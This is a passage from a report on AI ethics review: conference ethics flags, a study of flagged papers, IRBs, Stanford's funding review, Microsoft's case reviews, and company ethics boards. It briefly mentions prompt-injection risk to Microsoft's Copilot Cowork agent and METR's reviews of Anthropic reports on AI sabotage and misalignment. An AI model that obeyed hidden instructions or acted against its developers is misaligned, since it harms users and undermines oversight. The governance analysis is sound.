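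According to the latest call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers only advise the ordinary programme committee, which alone accepts or rejects papers. In rare cases, the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit.

Computer security conferences work similarly. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines the four leading ones, three of which have a research ethics committee. One or two committee members examine a flagged paper, question its authors and make a recommendation. The programme chairs then decide, and they sometimes publish a paper with a statement about its ethics attached.

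Research is normally finished by the time it reaches ethics review, which limits what a reviewer can usefully ask for. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS made public in 2021. In 64 of them, the reviewer recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation. In only 6, the reviewer recommended removing something, such as experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. One reviewer said the authors did not have to "fix" the problems, only to discuss how they affected the value of the model.

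Authors who replied were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But according to Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS only checked that they had made the changes if acceptance was conditional on them.

### How often a flag affects the decision

Conferences rarely accept papers conditionally, and they reject papers on ethical grounds even less often. The figures below are not strictly comparable because each conference counted slightly different things.

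| Conference | Papers flagged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 31 had confirmed problems; chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 accepted on conditions |
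| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 needed a full ethics review; the ethics committee recommended rejecting 4 |

The 2020 numbers look severe because NeurIPS sent only promising papers to its ethics reviewers. To meet the conditions, some authors had to rewrite their impact statements, and others had to remove problematic datasets. The chairs gave no criteria for the four rejections. A computer scientist who quoted their account in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because their questions are unwelcome.

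In 2021, NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those it was likely to reject anyway. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. The chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. The language-processing conference NAACL conditionally accepted seven papers that year, and according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of their authors had to clarify matters such as how they had treated human subjects. At ICLR in 2023, the chairs reported no rejections on ethical grounds. They either accepted the remaining papers without conditions after the authors explained themselves, or rejected them on technical merit.

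The number of flagged papers has since grown. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502, or 3.77% of submissions, and its ethics chairs took a fall in the rate since 2022 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. NeurIPS (2024) then reported 958, or 5.48%. Researchers' attention to ethics probably didn't rise and fall within two years. The rate also depends on the review form, the instructions and which topics are popular. NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers in 2024 and, according to NeurIPS (2025), 641 the following year. ICML had only 56 in 2026, for 24,661 submissions.

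A reviewer who flags a paper over an ethical concern may be wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, two ethics reviewers read most of the flagged papers. Both found no ethical issue in about 35% of these papers, and they disagreed about another 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track that year, and that the chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. More than 112 flags came with no explanation, so the ethics reviewers had to guess what the problem was.

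Reviewers also miss problems. In both years, the organisers searched submissions for terms such as facial recognition and surveillance, and found papers that should have been flagged. Flagging is also inconsistent. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same papers. Of 882 papers that both reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

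### What happens to a flagged paper afterwards

Earlier studies of ethics review followed papers only up to the conference's decision. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know what authors do next, when the reviewers who raised an ethical concern can no longer affect the outcome. They used ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

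They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and looked for the ticked box. They found no public flags for 2021. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because ICLR grew. Of the 2,498 papers flagged in total, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Those papers were hard to find again because authors often change the title, the abstract and even the list of co-authors. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project. Then they found the passage in the original review that raised the ethical concern and compared the corresponding parts of the old and new versions.

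The hiring example from earlier sections illustrates the kinds of change the researchers looked for. Suppose a reviewer flags a paper on ranking job applications because the method may penalise people with career gaps. If the authors add a sentence admitting the risk, the change is mainly rhetorical. If they run the career-gap test and retrain the model, they have changed their methods. If they decide to share the trained model only with approved researchers, they have changed a procedure.

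| What changed in the new version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors made real improvements to the 76 papers in the last three rows. They added safety evaluations, obtained consent or approval from an institutional review board, removed details that identified people, or restricted access to data. In the other 370, the research that worried the reviewer did not change.

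To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen for variety rather than to represent the larger group. The research seemed to have changed after the flag in 11 papers, the relevant practice seemed to predate the flag in 6, and nothing seemed to have changed in 8. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Some of those concessions were missing from the versions they submitted elsewhere.

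This is unsurprising given the incentives. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers mentioned ethics, and the others wanted to discuss technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern gave the paper a higher score than the others did. An author who wants to publish will spend the next few months on the majority's objections. Reviewers also have reasons to be insincere. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some raised their scores just to end the discussion with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

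The researchers also invited one author from each of the 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One described the new version as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and thought reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". Another, who compared review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

The remaining author had done much more. After accepting several of the reviewers' concerns as fair, the author cut the part they had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to label the data again. Yet the author still thought the main criticism was about presentation, and called peer review "an editorial process". So a team can do a lot of new work after a rejection without believing that the reviewers changed the direction of its research. Three volunteers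 cannot show how common these attitudes are.

Acceptance decisions in peer review are somewhat more consistent than coin flips. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the NeurIPS experiment with duplicate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23% of cases, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run the process again. Ethics flags were even less consistent, with an overlap of 3 papers in 23. This suggests that researchers who ignore a flag and submit the same paper elsewhere have a good chance of not having the problem raised again.

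### How far to trust the 17%

The study is most likely to miss the cases where a flag had the greatest effect. If a reviewer convinces an author that a project is harmful and the author abandons it, there is no second paper to find. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge this. They traced only 24% of the 1,857 papers, and the other 1,411 include abandoned projects, papers still awaiting publication and papers the search failed to match. Papers flagged in 2026 had also had less time to be published elsewhere. If 100 of the missing papers were projects dropped on ethical grounds (an arbitrary number, since nobody knows the true one), the share that changed would rise from 17% to 32%.

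Mistaken flags also make the result look worse than it is, because an author who receives one has nothing to fix. This may matter more for rejected papers than for accepted ones. In 2023, for example, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Many of the flags in the study may therefore have been raised by one reviewer and never checked by a specialist. If a third of the 446 flags were mistaken, roughly the proportion at NeurIPS in 2021, the 76 changed papers would make up about 26% of the rest. Also allowing for 100 abandoned projects raises the figure to 44%, compared with the original 17%, but this is still less than half.

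I would add a more basic doubt about what counts as success.

The ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read mostly asked for more discussion. Nishi and colleagues would classify adding that discussion as a mainly rhetorical change, so their 153 papers in that category may include many whose authors complied fully with a modest request. This is a weakness of the review process as much as of the authors, since authors will mostly make only the changes a conference asks for.

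Other problems could make 17% too high. The study has no comparison group of rejected papers without flags, and some teams whose papers were not flagged presumably also add safety tests or obtain ethical approval before resubmitting. Some of the 76 teams may have made their changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new co-author or a different conference's rules. The sorting also involved judgment. The four researchers who did it met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

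The study does not cover the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected by ICLR nor withdrawn by their authors. A conference has the most power over these papers, because it can refuse to publish them until the authors make a change. The handful of conditional acceptances suggests that conferences seldom use this power, though it appears to work when they do. The study is good evidence that a flag loses most of its effect once a paper is rejected, but it cannot show how much flags achieve overall.

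### Carrying flags forward and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would then assess it. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the flag or the earlier rejection.

That secrecy is important because, according to *Peer reviewing in ML*, a researcher's notes on a talk, reviewers give significantly lower scores to papers they know have been rejected before. The notes are weak evidence, but the risk is plausible, and it would be unfair to punish an author twice for a flag that may have been mistaken. The proposal would also remove the main reward for ignoring a concern, which is the chance that the next reviewers won't notice it.

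Disclosure depends on honesty, and at least one researcher in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues admitted to lying in ethics statements. Conferences could check disclosures against ICLR's public reviews, but not easily against reviews from conferences that keep rejected papers private. Authors could also avoid disclosing anything by posting the paper online without review.

Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. If reviewers at ICML had flagged papers in 2026 at the rate NeurIPS reported for 2024, ICML's 56 ethics reviewers would have had about 1,350 papers, or 24 each with only one reviewer per paper. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take no more than five. Adding old flags to the new ones would be feasible only with many more specialists, or if conferences first discarded the flags that are obviously mistaken. ACL's ethics chairs screened flagged papers this way in 2024 and sent only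 75 of the 391 for full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

The other main proposal is to review ethics before researchers collect data. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a short, early ethics submission from anyone who wants to submit a full paper later. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that researchers should consider the effects on society before they settle on their data, models and methods of evaluation. In the hiring example, a reviewer who asks about career gaps at the start can change which applications the team collects, whereas asking a year later will probably lead only to a sentence in the limitations section.

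It would be awkward for a conference to do this, though, because researchers often don't know where they will submit a paper or whether the idea will work. Some AI projects take only three months, so even a quick review would delay them noticeably. Conferences would also have to review many projects that never become papers. As Prunkl and colleagues point out, institutional review boards and funders already intervene early, which makes them better placed to ask the question. A conference could reasonably limit early review to projects with obvious risks, such as those that collect personal data or test attacks on systems in use.

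Security researchers have had similar ideas, including registering studies in advance and creating review boards shared between institutions. Their recent experience is also a warning about sudden rules. In 2025 the USENIX Security conference made ethics sections compulsory, and it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Conferences can enforce the presence of a section more easily than they can get researchers to think about it, and several of the 20 researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues feared that too much regulation would lead people to have a language model write it.

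### What colleagues can catch

The most common form of peer review in a company is code review. A developer proposes a change, and a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. The review takes place within hours or days, so a correction may take little work, whereas fixing the same mistake after a conference review may take months.

This kind of review is good at finding ethical problems that are visible in the code. If a developer puts postcodes back into a hiring model, a colleague who knows why they were removed can object before the change takes effect. The colleague might also notice that a fairness test silently leaves out applicants who did not state their ethnicity, or that the program stores names it does not need.

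Reading code reveals much less about a trained model than about ordinary software, because the model consists largely of numbers that nobody can interpret by looking at them. The code can be correct even when the model has learned from past decisions to mark down applicants with career gaps. To discover that, a colleague has to run the model on carefully chosen applications, compare the results and check where the data came from. A team has to set aside time for this work.

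Even expert readers overlook mistakes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error deliberately inserted into a paper. Code reviewers have some advantages over conference reviewers, since they know the system and can run it, but they may have helped choose the approach they are supposed to question. A colleague asked to check 40 changed lines is also unlikely to ask whether the company should rank applicants by computer at all.

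As far as the literature covered here shows, nobody has published a study of review by colleagues comparable to Nishi et al.'s, and companies rarely release the records such a study would need.

### When the employer reviews the paper

Researchers at large AI companies usually need their employer's permission before they submit a paper. Company reviewers check the science and look for inventions the company wants to patent, personal data and statements that could cause legal trouble. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford University also launched internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason.

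An employer has much more power over research than a conference does, because it can refuse permission to publish anywhere and can stop a project before it starts. It also has a financial interest in the outcome of the review, which most conference reviewers do not. Company reviewers can use the same authority to ask for a harmful dataset to be removed or for criticism of a product to be softened, and outsiders seldom see either request.

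A well-known dispute over a company's review of its own research took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had written a paper with several colleagues and outside researchers about the risks of large language models. They argued that training such models was expensive and bad for the environment, and that the models could learn racist, sexist and abusive language from their training data. Google was developing and using such models. Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, relying largely on press reports, write in *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (2022) that the company told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it.

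Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". In an email to staff that he made public, he wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told whom he had consulted about the paper, and that Google had declined to meet them and accepted her resignation.

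Gebru said that Google had fired her and that its stated reasons were a pretext for suppressing criticism of its practices. She considered the company's publication policy too restrictive and called its treatment of the paper censorship. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, said the message to anyone who wanted to do critical research was "We're not going to tolerate it". Google later fired Mitchell.

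The two sides agree that the company objected to the paper but disagree about why. Conference reviewers accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021, so people without a stake in Google's products thought it worth publishing. Dean's criticisms could still be right, because conferences often accept papers that omit relevant work. But such omissions normally lead to a request for revisions, so the order to withdraw the paper or remove a name makes Gebru's explanation easier to believe. Whatever the motive, the review greatly affected the researchers' careers but had little effect on the research, which was published anyway.

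Companies sometimes have good reasons for not publishing. If a company's researchers find a mathematical weakness in encryption that banks and websites rely on, publishing their methods in full could help attackers, so secrecy may well be the responsible choice. But it also prevents the usual reviewers, other cryptographers, from examining the work or judging how much needs to stay secret.

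## What can an ethics committee see, decide and stop?

An ethics committee can change a project before a paper or product comes out, but usually only if somebody refers the project to it. Most committees consider only some kinds of risk and get much of their information from the people under review. Some can refuse approval, while others can only advise. The best-documented committees have changed some projects and stopped a few, though outsiders can rarely find out how many.

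Four main kinds of committee review AI work. The table describes typical examples.

| Form | What it reviews | Who sits on it | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University board (in the US, an IRB) | Risks to people who take part in research | Researchers, plus at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the university | The study plan, consent forms and data protection measures | Refuse approval, so the study cannot start |
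| Internal company committee | Products and customer projects | Employees, such as engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists | What colleagues submit, which can include confidential test results | Anything from advice to a veto |
| Outside advisory board | Questions the company brings to it | Academics, campaigners and other experts | What the company chooses to share | Advise, and resign if the company ignores the advice |
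| Review tied to research funding | Risks to society from proposed research | Academics from several disciplines | The grant proposal and a statement about its risks | Recommend that the funder withhold the money |

An ethics committee rarely has both good information and independence. Employees on an internal committee can question the engineers and read their test results, but the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. Members of an outside board can resign without losing their main income, but they may know only what the company tells them.

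### Why an IRB can approve research with harmful uses

The American IRB system grew out of research scandals, notably the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule turn these principles into requirements.

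Many AI projects never go before an IRB, because the Common Rule covers research about people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, don't count a study of an algorithm as human subjects research. A team can therefore train a face recognition model on existing photographs without the review it would need for a short questionnaire.

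Even when a project needs approval, the federal rules state that an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the knowledge gained from the study.

Suppose researchers want to develop a sensor that detects stress in office workers. The institutional review board asks whether the volunteers understand the experiment, whether it could harm them, and who will see their data. If the answers are satisfactory, it approves the study. An employer could later use the sensor to identify and dismiss people who cope badly with pressure, but the board may not count that against the study, even if the researchers mention the risk.

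There is a reasonable case for this limit. A board that could reject research for its effects on society could also block studies whose findings might be politically unwelcome, and its members may know little about how technologies spread. But some of the computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues trusted their IRB to identify harms that it has no authority to consider.

### Stanford's review before funding

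Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. They made the review a condition of grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), because even researchers whose work doesn't require IRB approval need funding.

Applicants attach a statement, usually a page or longer, to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the research to reduce those risks. The organisers began asking for this explanation after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

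HAI first selects proposals on merit, then sends the ones it wants to fund to the review panel. At least two academics read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective. They comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The full panel discusses the proposals that raise the most concern and asks some applicants to respond. A chair then works with those applicants until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. HAI makes the final decision and doesn't release any money until the review is complete. Under the original design, researchers also report on their commitments each year.

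One of the first proposals was for a stress sensor like the one described above. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers or governments could misuse it, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The applicants replied with plans to protect the data, which did not address what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. An employer could still ignore those papers, so the review improved the project somewhat but did not remove the risk the applicants had identified.

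A team building AI tutors made more commitments to the panel. The panel pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled might focus on those easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to work with experts on educational equity and to test whether the system worked for different groups. After the panel asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, the team also agreed to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

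In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share across all 35 would be roughly 38%.

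Interviews with 16 researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" means. Four named a specific change they had made, including one who had changed the project's main research question. Six had barely started and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's advice came too late because the team had already collected its data. These are self-reports from people who had just received grants, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Even so, four out of 16 is a respectable result for a process that asked most researchers to write about a page.

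All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a reply would do so only if they had to. This suggests that a voluntary review would miss many projects. The respondents' main complaint was that they wanted more help. Panellists raised new risks in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals but suggested specific ways to reduce risks only six times. A medical researcher said the review had not helped with the hard part, which was judging whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

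By November 2024, the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from its organisers to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The organisers had also added more guidance and examples to the statement form.

The new form helped one team realise that its algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could also help someone design poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was not enough, so the team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The team went back to the panel, which began developing its own framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

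The programme's power depends on its control of funding. A team that can fund the same project elsewhere can avoid the review, and most funders don't ask the same questions. Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention possible harms. The Stanford group wants the National Science Foundation to ask about harm in the section where applicants already describe benefits to society.

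### One request through Microsoft's review

A company can stop a project without a funder's help by refusing to build it. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency's request that went through the company's Sensitive Uses review. The agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the building.

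The review began when an employee reported the three uses through a central submission tool. Microsoft trains its staff, including salespeople, to report projects that might meet the criteria for review. The tool sends each report to a local responsible AI champion.

The champion gathers the facts and checks whether an earlier decision already covers the case. Here, the champion assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer, and they decided that all three uses needed further review. The case then went to a group of specialists from Aether, the company's internal advisory committee on AI. If a case is new and important enough, it can go on to the main committee and then to senior executives, who make the final decision.

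The specialists refused to support using the technology in traffic stops because they considered it too immature for a setting where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft cites studies showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities. The company explained the problem to the agency, which dropped the idea.

The group allowed a trial system for the two prison uses on the condition that people kept control of decisions, the agency trained its staff, and the two organisations exchanged feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

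The reviewers considered each use separately, so they could reject the most dangerous one without turning away the customer. The distinction also makes technical sense because a prison system compares each face with a limited list of known people. Prison staff have time to check a doubtful match, but a police officer at the roadside may have to act on one immediately.

The review had weaknesses too. Much of the information came from the sales team and the customer, who both had reasons to want the system. Microsoft mentions no consultation with drivers or prisoners. Its account ends with the conditions, so readers don't learn how often the trial system made mistakes or whether the prison trained its staff.

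Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI now runs the company's review, and Aether mainly advises on new problems, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website. Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, co-founded the committee in 2016 and chaired it. According to the page, reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer projects and limit others. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also describes the company's list of restricted uses, so an existing rule can settle some cases without a committee debate.

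The review now handles almost nine cases a week. Microsoft says over 30% of the cases submitted in the year to June 2026 involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom projects for particular customers. Over the same period, staff also assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a broader review. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements the product must meet. This makes the volume manageable, but a careless answer can send a risky product through a lighter review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to prevent this.

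One recent case was Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar. Reviewers and the company's red team identified several risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could take control of the agent. The finished product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. Microsoft doesn't say which safeguards the reviewers asked for and which the product team had already planned, so the case is weak evidence of the review's effect.

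### Review boards in other organisations

Few companies describe their committees in this much detail. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight had a board that reviewed algorithms, although none of the boards was called an "algorithm review board".

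| Sector | Who sits on the board | What it reviews | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, and people from industry and non-profits | Projects, according to risk | None |
| Technology | At least one technical person and one who studies technology's social effects | Documents | None |
| Health | Members including senior managers, who make up a third of the board | Everything | Majority vote |
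| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and medicine | Documents | Unanimous vote |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | Projects that developers bring to it | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, with more scrutiny for higher risks | Consensus |

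Hadley and colleagues chose people from varied organisations who were likely to have experience of responsible AI, so 8 out of 17 is not an estimate of how common these boards are. In Baldwin and colleagues' larger sample, 55% of managers reported an ethics committee, but their answers don't show what those committees do. The interviews suggest that the word "committee" covers everything from clinicians who comment when asked to a bank's risk officers, whose approval every model needs.

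The two finance boards and three of the four health boards could stop a project. Banks already employed people to check their lending and investment models, and hospitals had long reviewed risks to patients. Adding AI projects to these reviews is easier than creating a new authority. When Hadley and colleagues asked what makes internal oversight succeed, 10 participants mentioned fitting it into existing procedures. Six mentioned support from senior leaders, which can bring staff and money, and three considered this support the most important factor.

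Members need enough time as well as authority. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one participant said it was hard to get reviews on time from people whose main job was something else. The other three made membership part of certain jobs. At one finance company, reviews of low-risk models could be almost instant, while reviews of complex models took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approving software for use with electronic patient records could take more than a year. Several participants wanted the board involved from the planning stage, when a team can still change direction easily.

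Some organisations also gave one senior official responsibility for approving algorithms. That person can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is accountable. But participants worried that one official could have too much work, too little expertise or a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement could collapse if the official left. They generally preferred a committee with varied expertise. None thought an IRB would be enough, partly because IRBs don't monitor a system after release.

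Hadley and colleagues conclude that these boards are among the more effective ways to oversee AI inside an organisation. They rely on participants' opinions, since nobody compared projects with and without a board. Participants struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews or registered tools, and one finance board pointed to a lack of public failures. But a board can carry out many reviews while approving everything, and a company can avoid public failures through luck. Counting the problems a board catches before release is more informative, though a high number could come from careless developers rather than a careful board.

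### Outside boards at Google and Axon

Appointing outsiders should make a committee more independent, but the company still chooses them and decides how long the committee lasts. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member declined to take part. Google cancelled the council just over a week after announcing it, before its first meeting.

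Google chose the council without getting its own employees to accept it. The council's failure shows that members need the trust of the people whose work they are supposed to influence. Because the council never gave any advice, we can't tell from its failure whether Google would have listened.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a longer-lasting board of outside experts. In 2019 the company agreed not to put face recognition in its body cameras after the board advised against it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members recalled that they had influenced some of the company's decisions for a time.

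Members of Axon's ethics board resigned over a plan for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of such drones for limited police use, according to the resigning members' statement as quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools and other possible targets, surrounded by surveillance cameras.

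Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged chief executive Rick Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Within a week, nine of the 12 members had resigned, and PBS reported that Axon had halted the project.

A public dispute apparently stopped the larger plan after the board's vote had failed to. The resignations came amid wider criticism, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. Members who cannot veto a project can still embarrass the company if they are free to speak publicly, especially if they are respected experts. But they can protest by resigning only once, and afterwards they cannot advise the company from inside. The nine members had already resigned when Axon bought a company that makes military drones.

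### What an outside reviewer can learn from limited access

An outside reviewer can also assess a company's safety claims without joining a board. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on the risks of its models. METR is not an ethics committee and cannot stop a release, but its reviews show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access.

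For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2026) used public evidence, its own tests, and confidential material from Anthropic. The tests included measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and the confidential material included an unpublished version of the report. METR could therefore check some claims about the model's abilities itself, but had to rely on Anthropic for much of what it knew about safeguards inside the company.

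Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and published both versions with an appendix explaining the differences. Outsiders can therefore see how METR's assessment changed, which companies' internal committees seldom allow.

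METR's *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assesses Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

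### Are ethics committees decorative?

Critics suspect that companies set up ethics committees to look responsible while continuing as before, a form of symbolic compliance. Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. Three of the eight boards described to Hadley and colleagues could not stop anything, Axon went ahead with its announcement against its board's advice, and Google abolished its council before it could give any advice. Stanford's panel could recommend withholding money, but it supported all of its first 41 proposals.

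A committee can change projects without rejecting them. Stanford's panel supported an AI tutor only after the researchers agreed to several changes. People also behave differently when they expect a review. One engineer at Stanford said the team had spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. A company team that expects a refusal may drop an idea without submitting it, and the committee will have no record of it.

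Some committees' decisions have also led their companies to give up business or a possible product. Microsoft turned down the traffic-stop system although it had a willing customer, and Axon gave up face recognition in its body cameras. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft also cited its refusal of a California police request for real-time face recognition. This may be the traffic-stop case again rather than a second refusal. Companies choose which cases to publicise, and they are more likely to describe a refusal that makes them look principled than a harmful project their committee approved.

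The charge is therefore too broad, though it is fair for some committees. If every model needs a board's approval, as in finance, the board has a real opportunity to stop harm. A board that can only comment on what developers choose to bring it depends on their goodwill. Employees also need a way to raise concerns when their managers don't refer a project to the committee. Ryan and colleagues recommend outside ethics audits and independent organisations for whistle-blowers alongside internal committees.

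Companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing what their committees decided. Microsoft publishes its total number of cases, which shows that employees use the review, but not how many projects the reviewers refused, changed or approved as submitted. It could publish those numbers without naming a customer or revealing a trade secret. It could also report how many customers had met their conditions a year later, which would show whether a customer that promised to train prison staff, for example, had done so.

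## Why do stated principles often fail to change products?

Stated principles often fail to change products because the people who want to apply them can't delay a launch, spend money or overrule a product manager. Interviews support this explanation best, but it isn't complete. Some principles are too abstract to apply, some developers lack the skills to apply them, and many products combine parts from several companies that each regard preventing harm as somebody else's job. A few researchers reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice, arguing that people only work out what a principle means while building something.

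Deng and colleagues counted how often the more familiar explanations came up in the 161 studies they reviewed. More than 120 studies reported that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work, and more than 120 reported that practitioners lack expertise or training, so at least 81 must have reported both. More than 100 reported that guidance and tools are too abstract for real projects. These counts show only how common a complaint is, which may differ from how much damage the problem does. For example, a developer who never gets time for fairness testing may never discover that they don't know how to do it.

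### Abstract principles and missing skills

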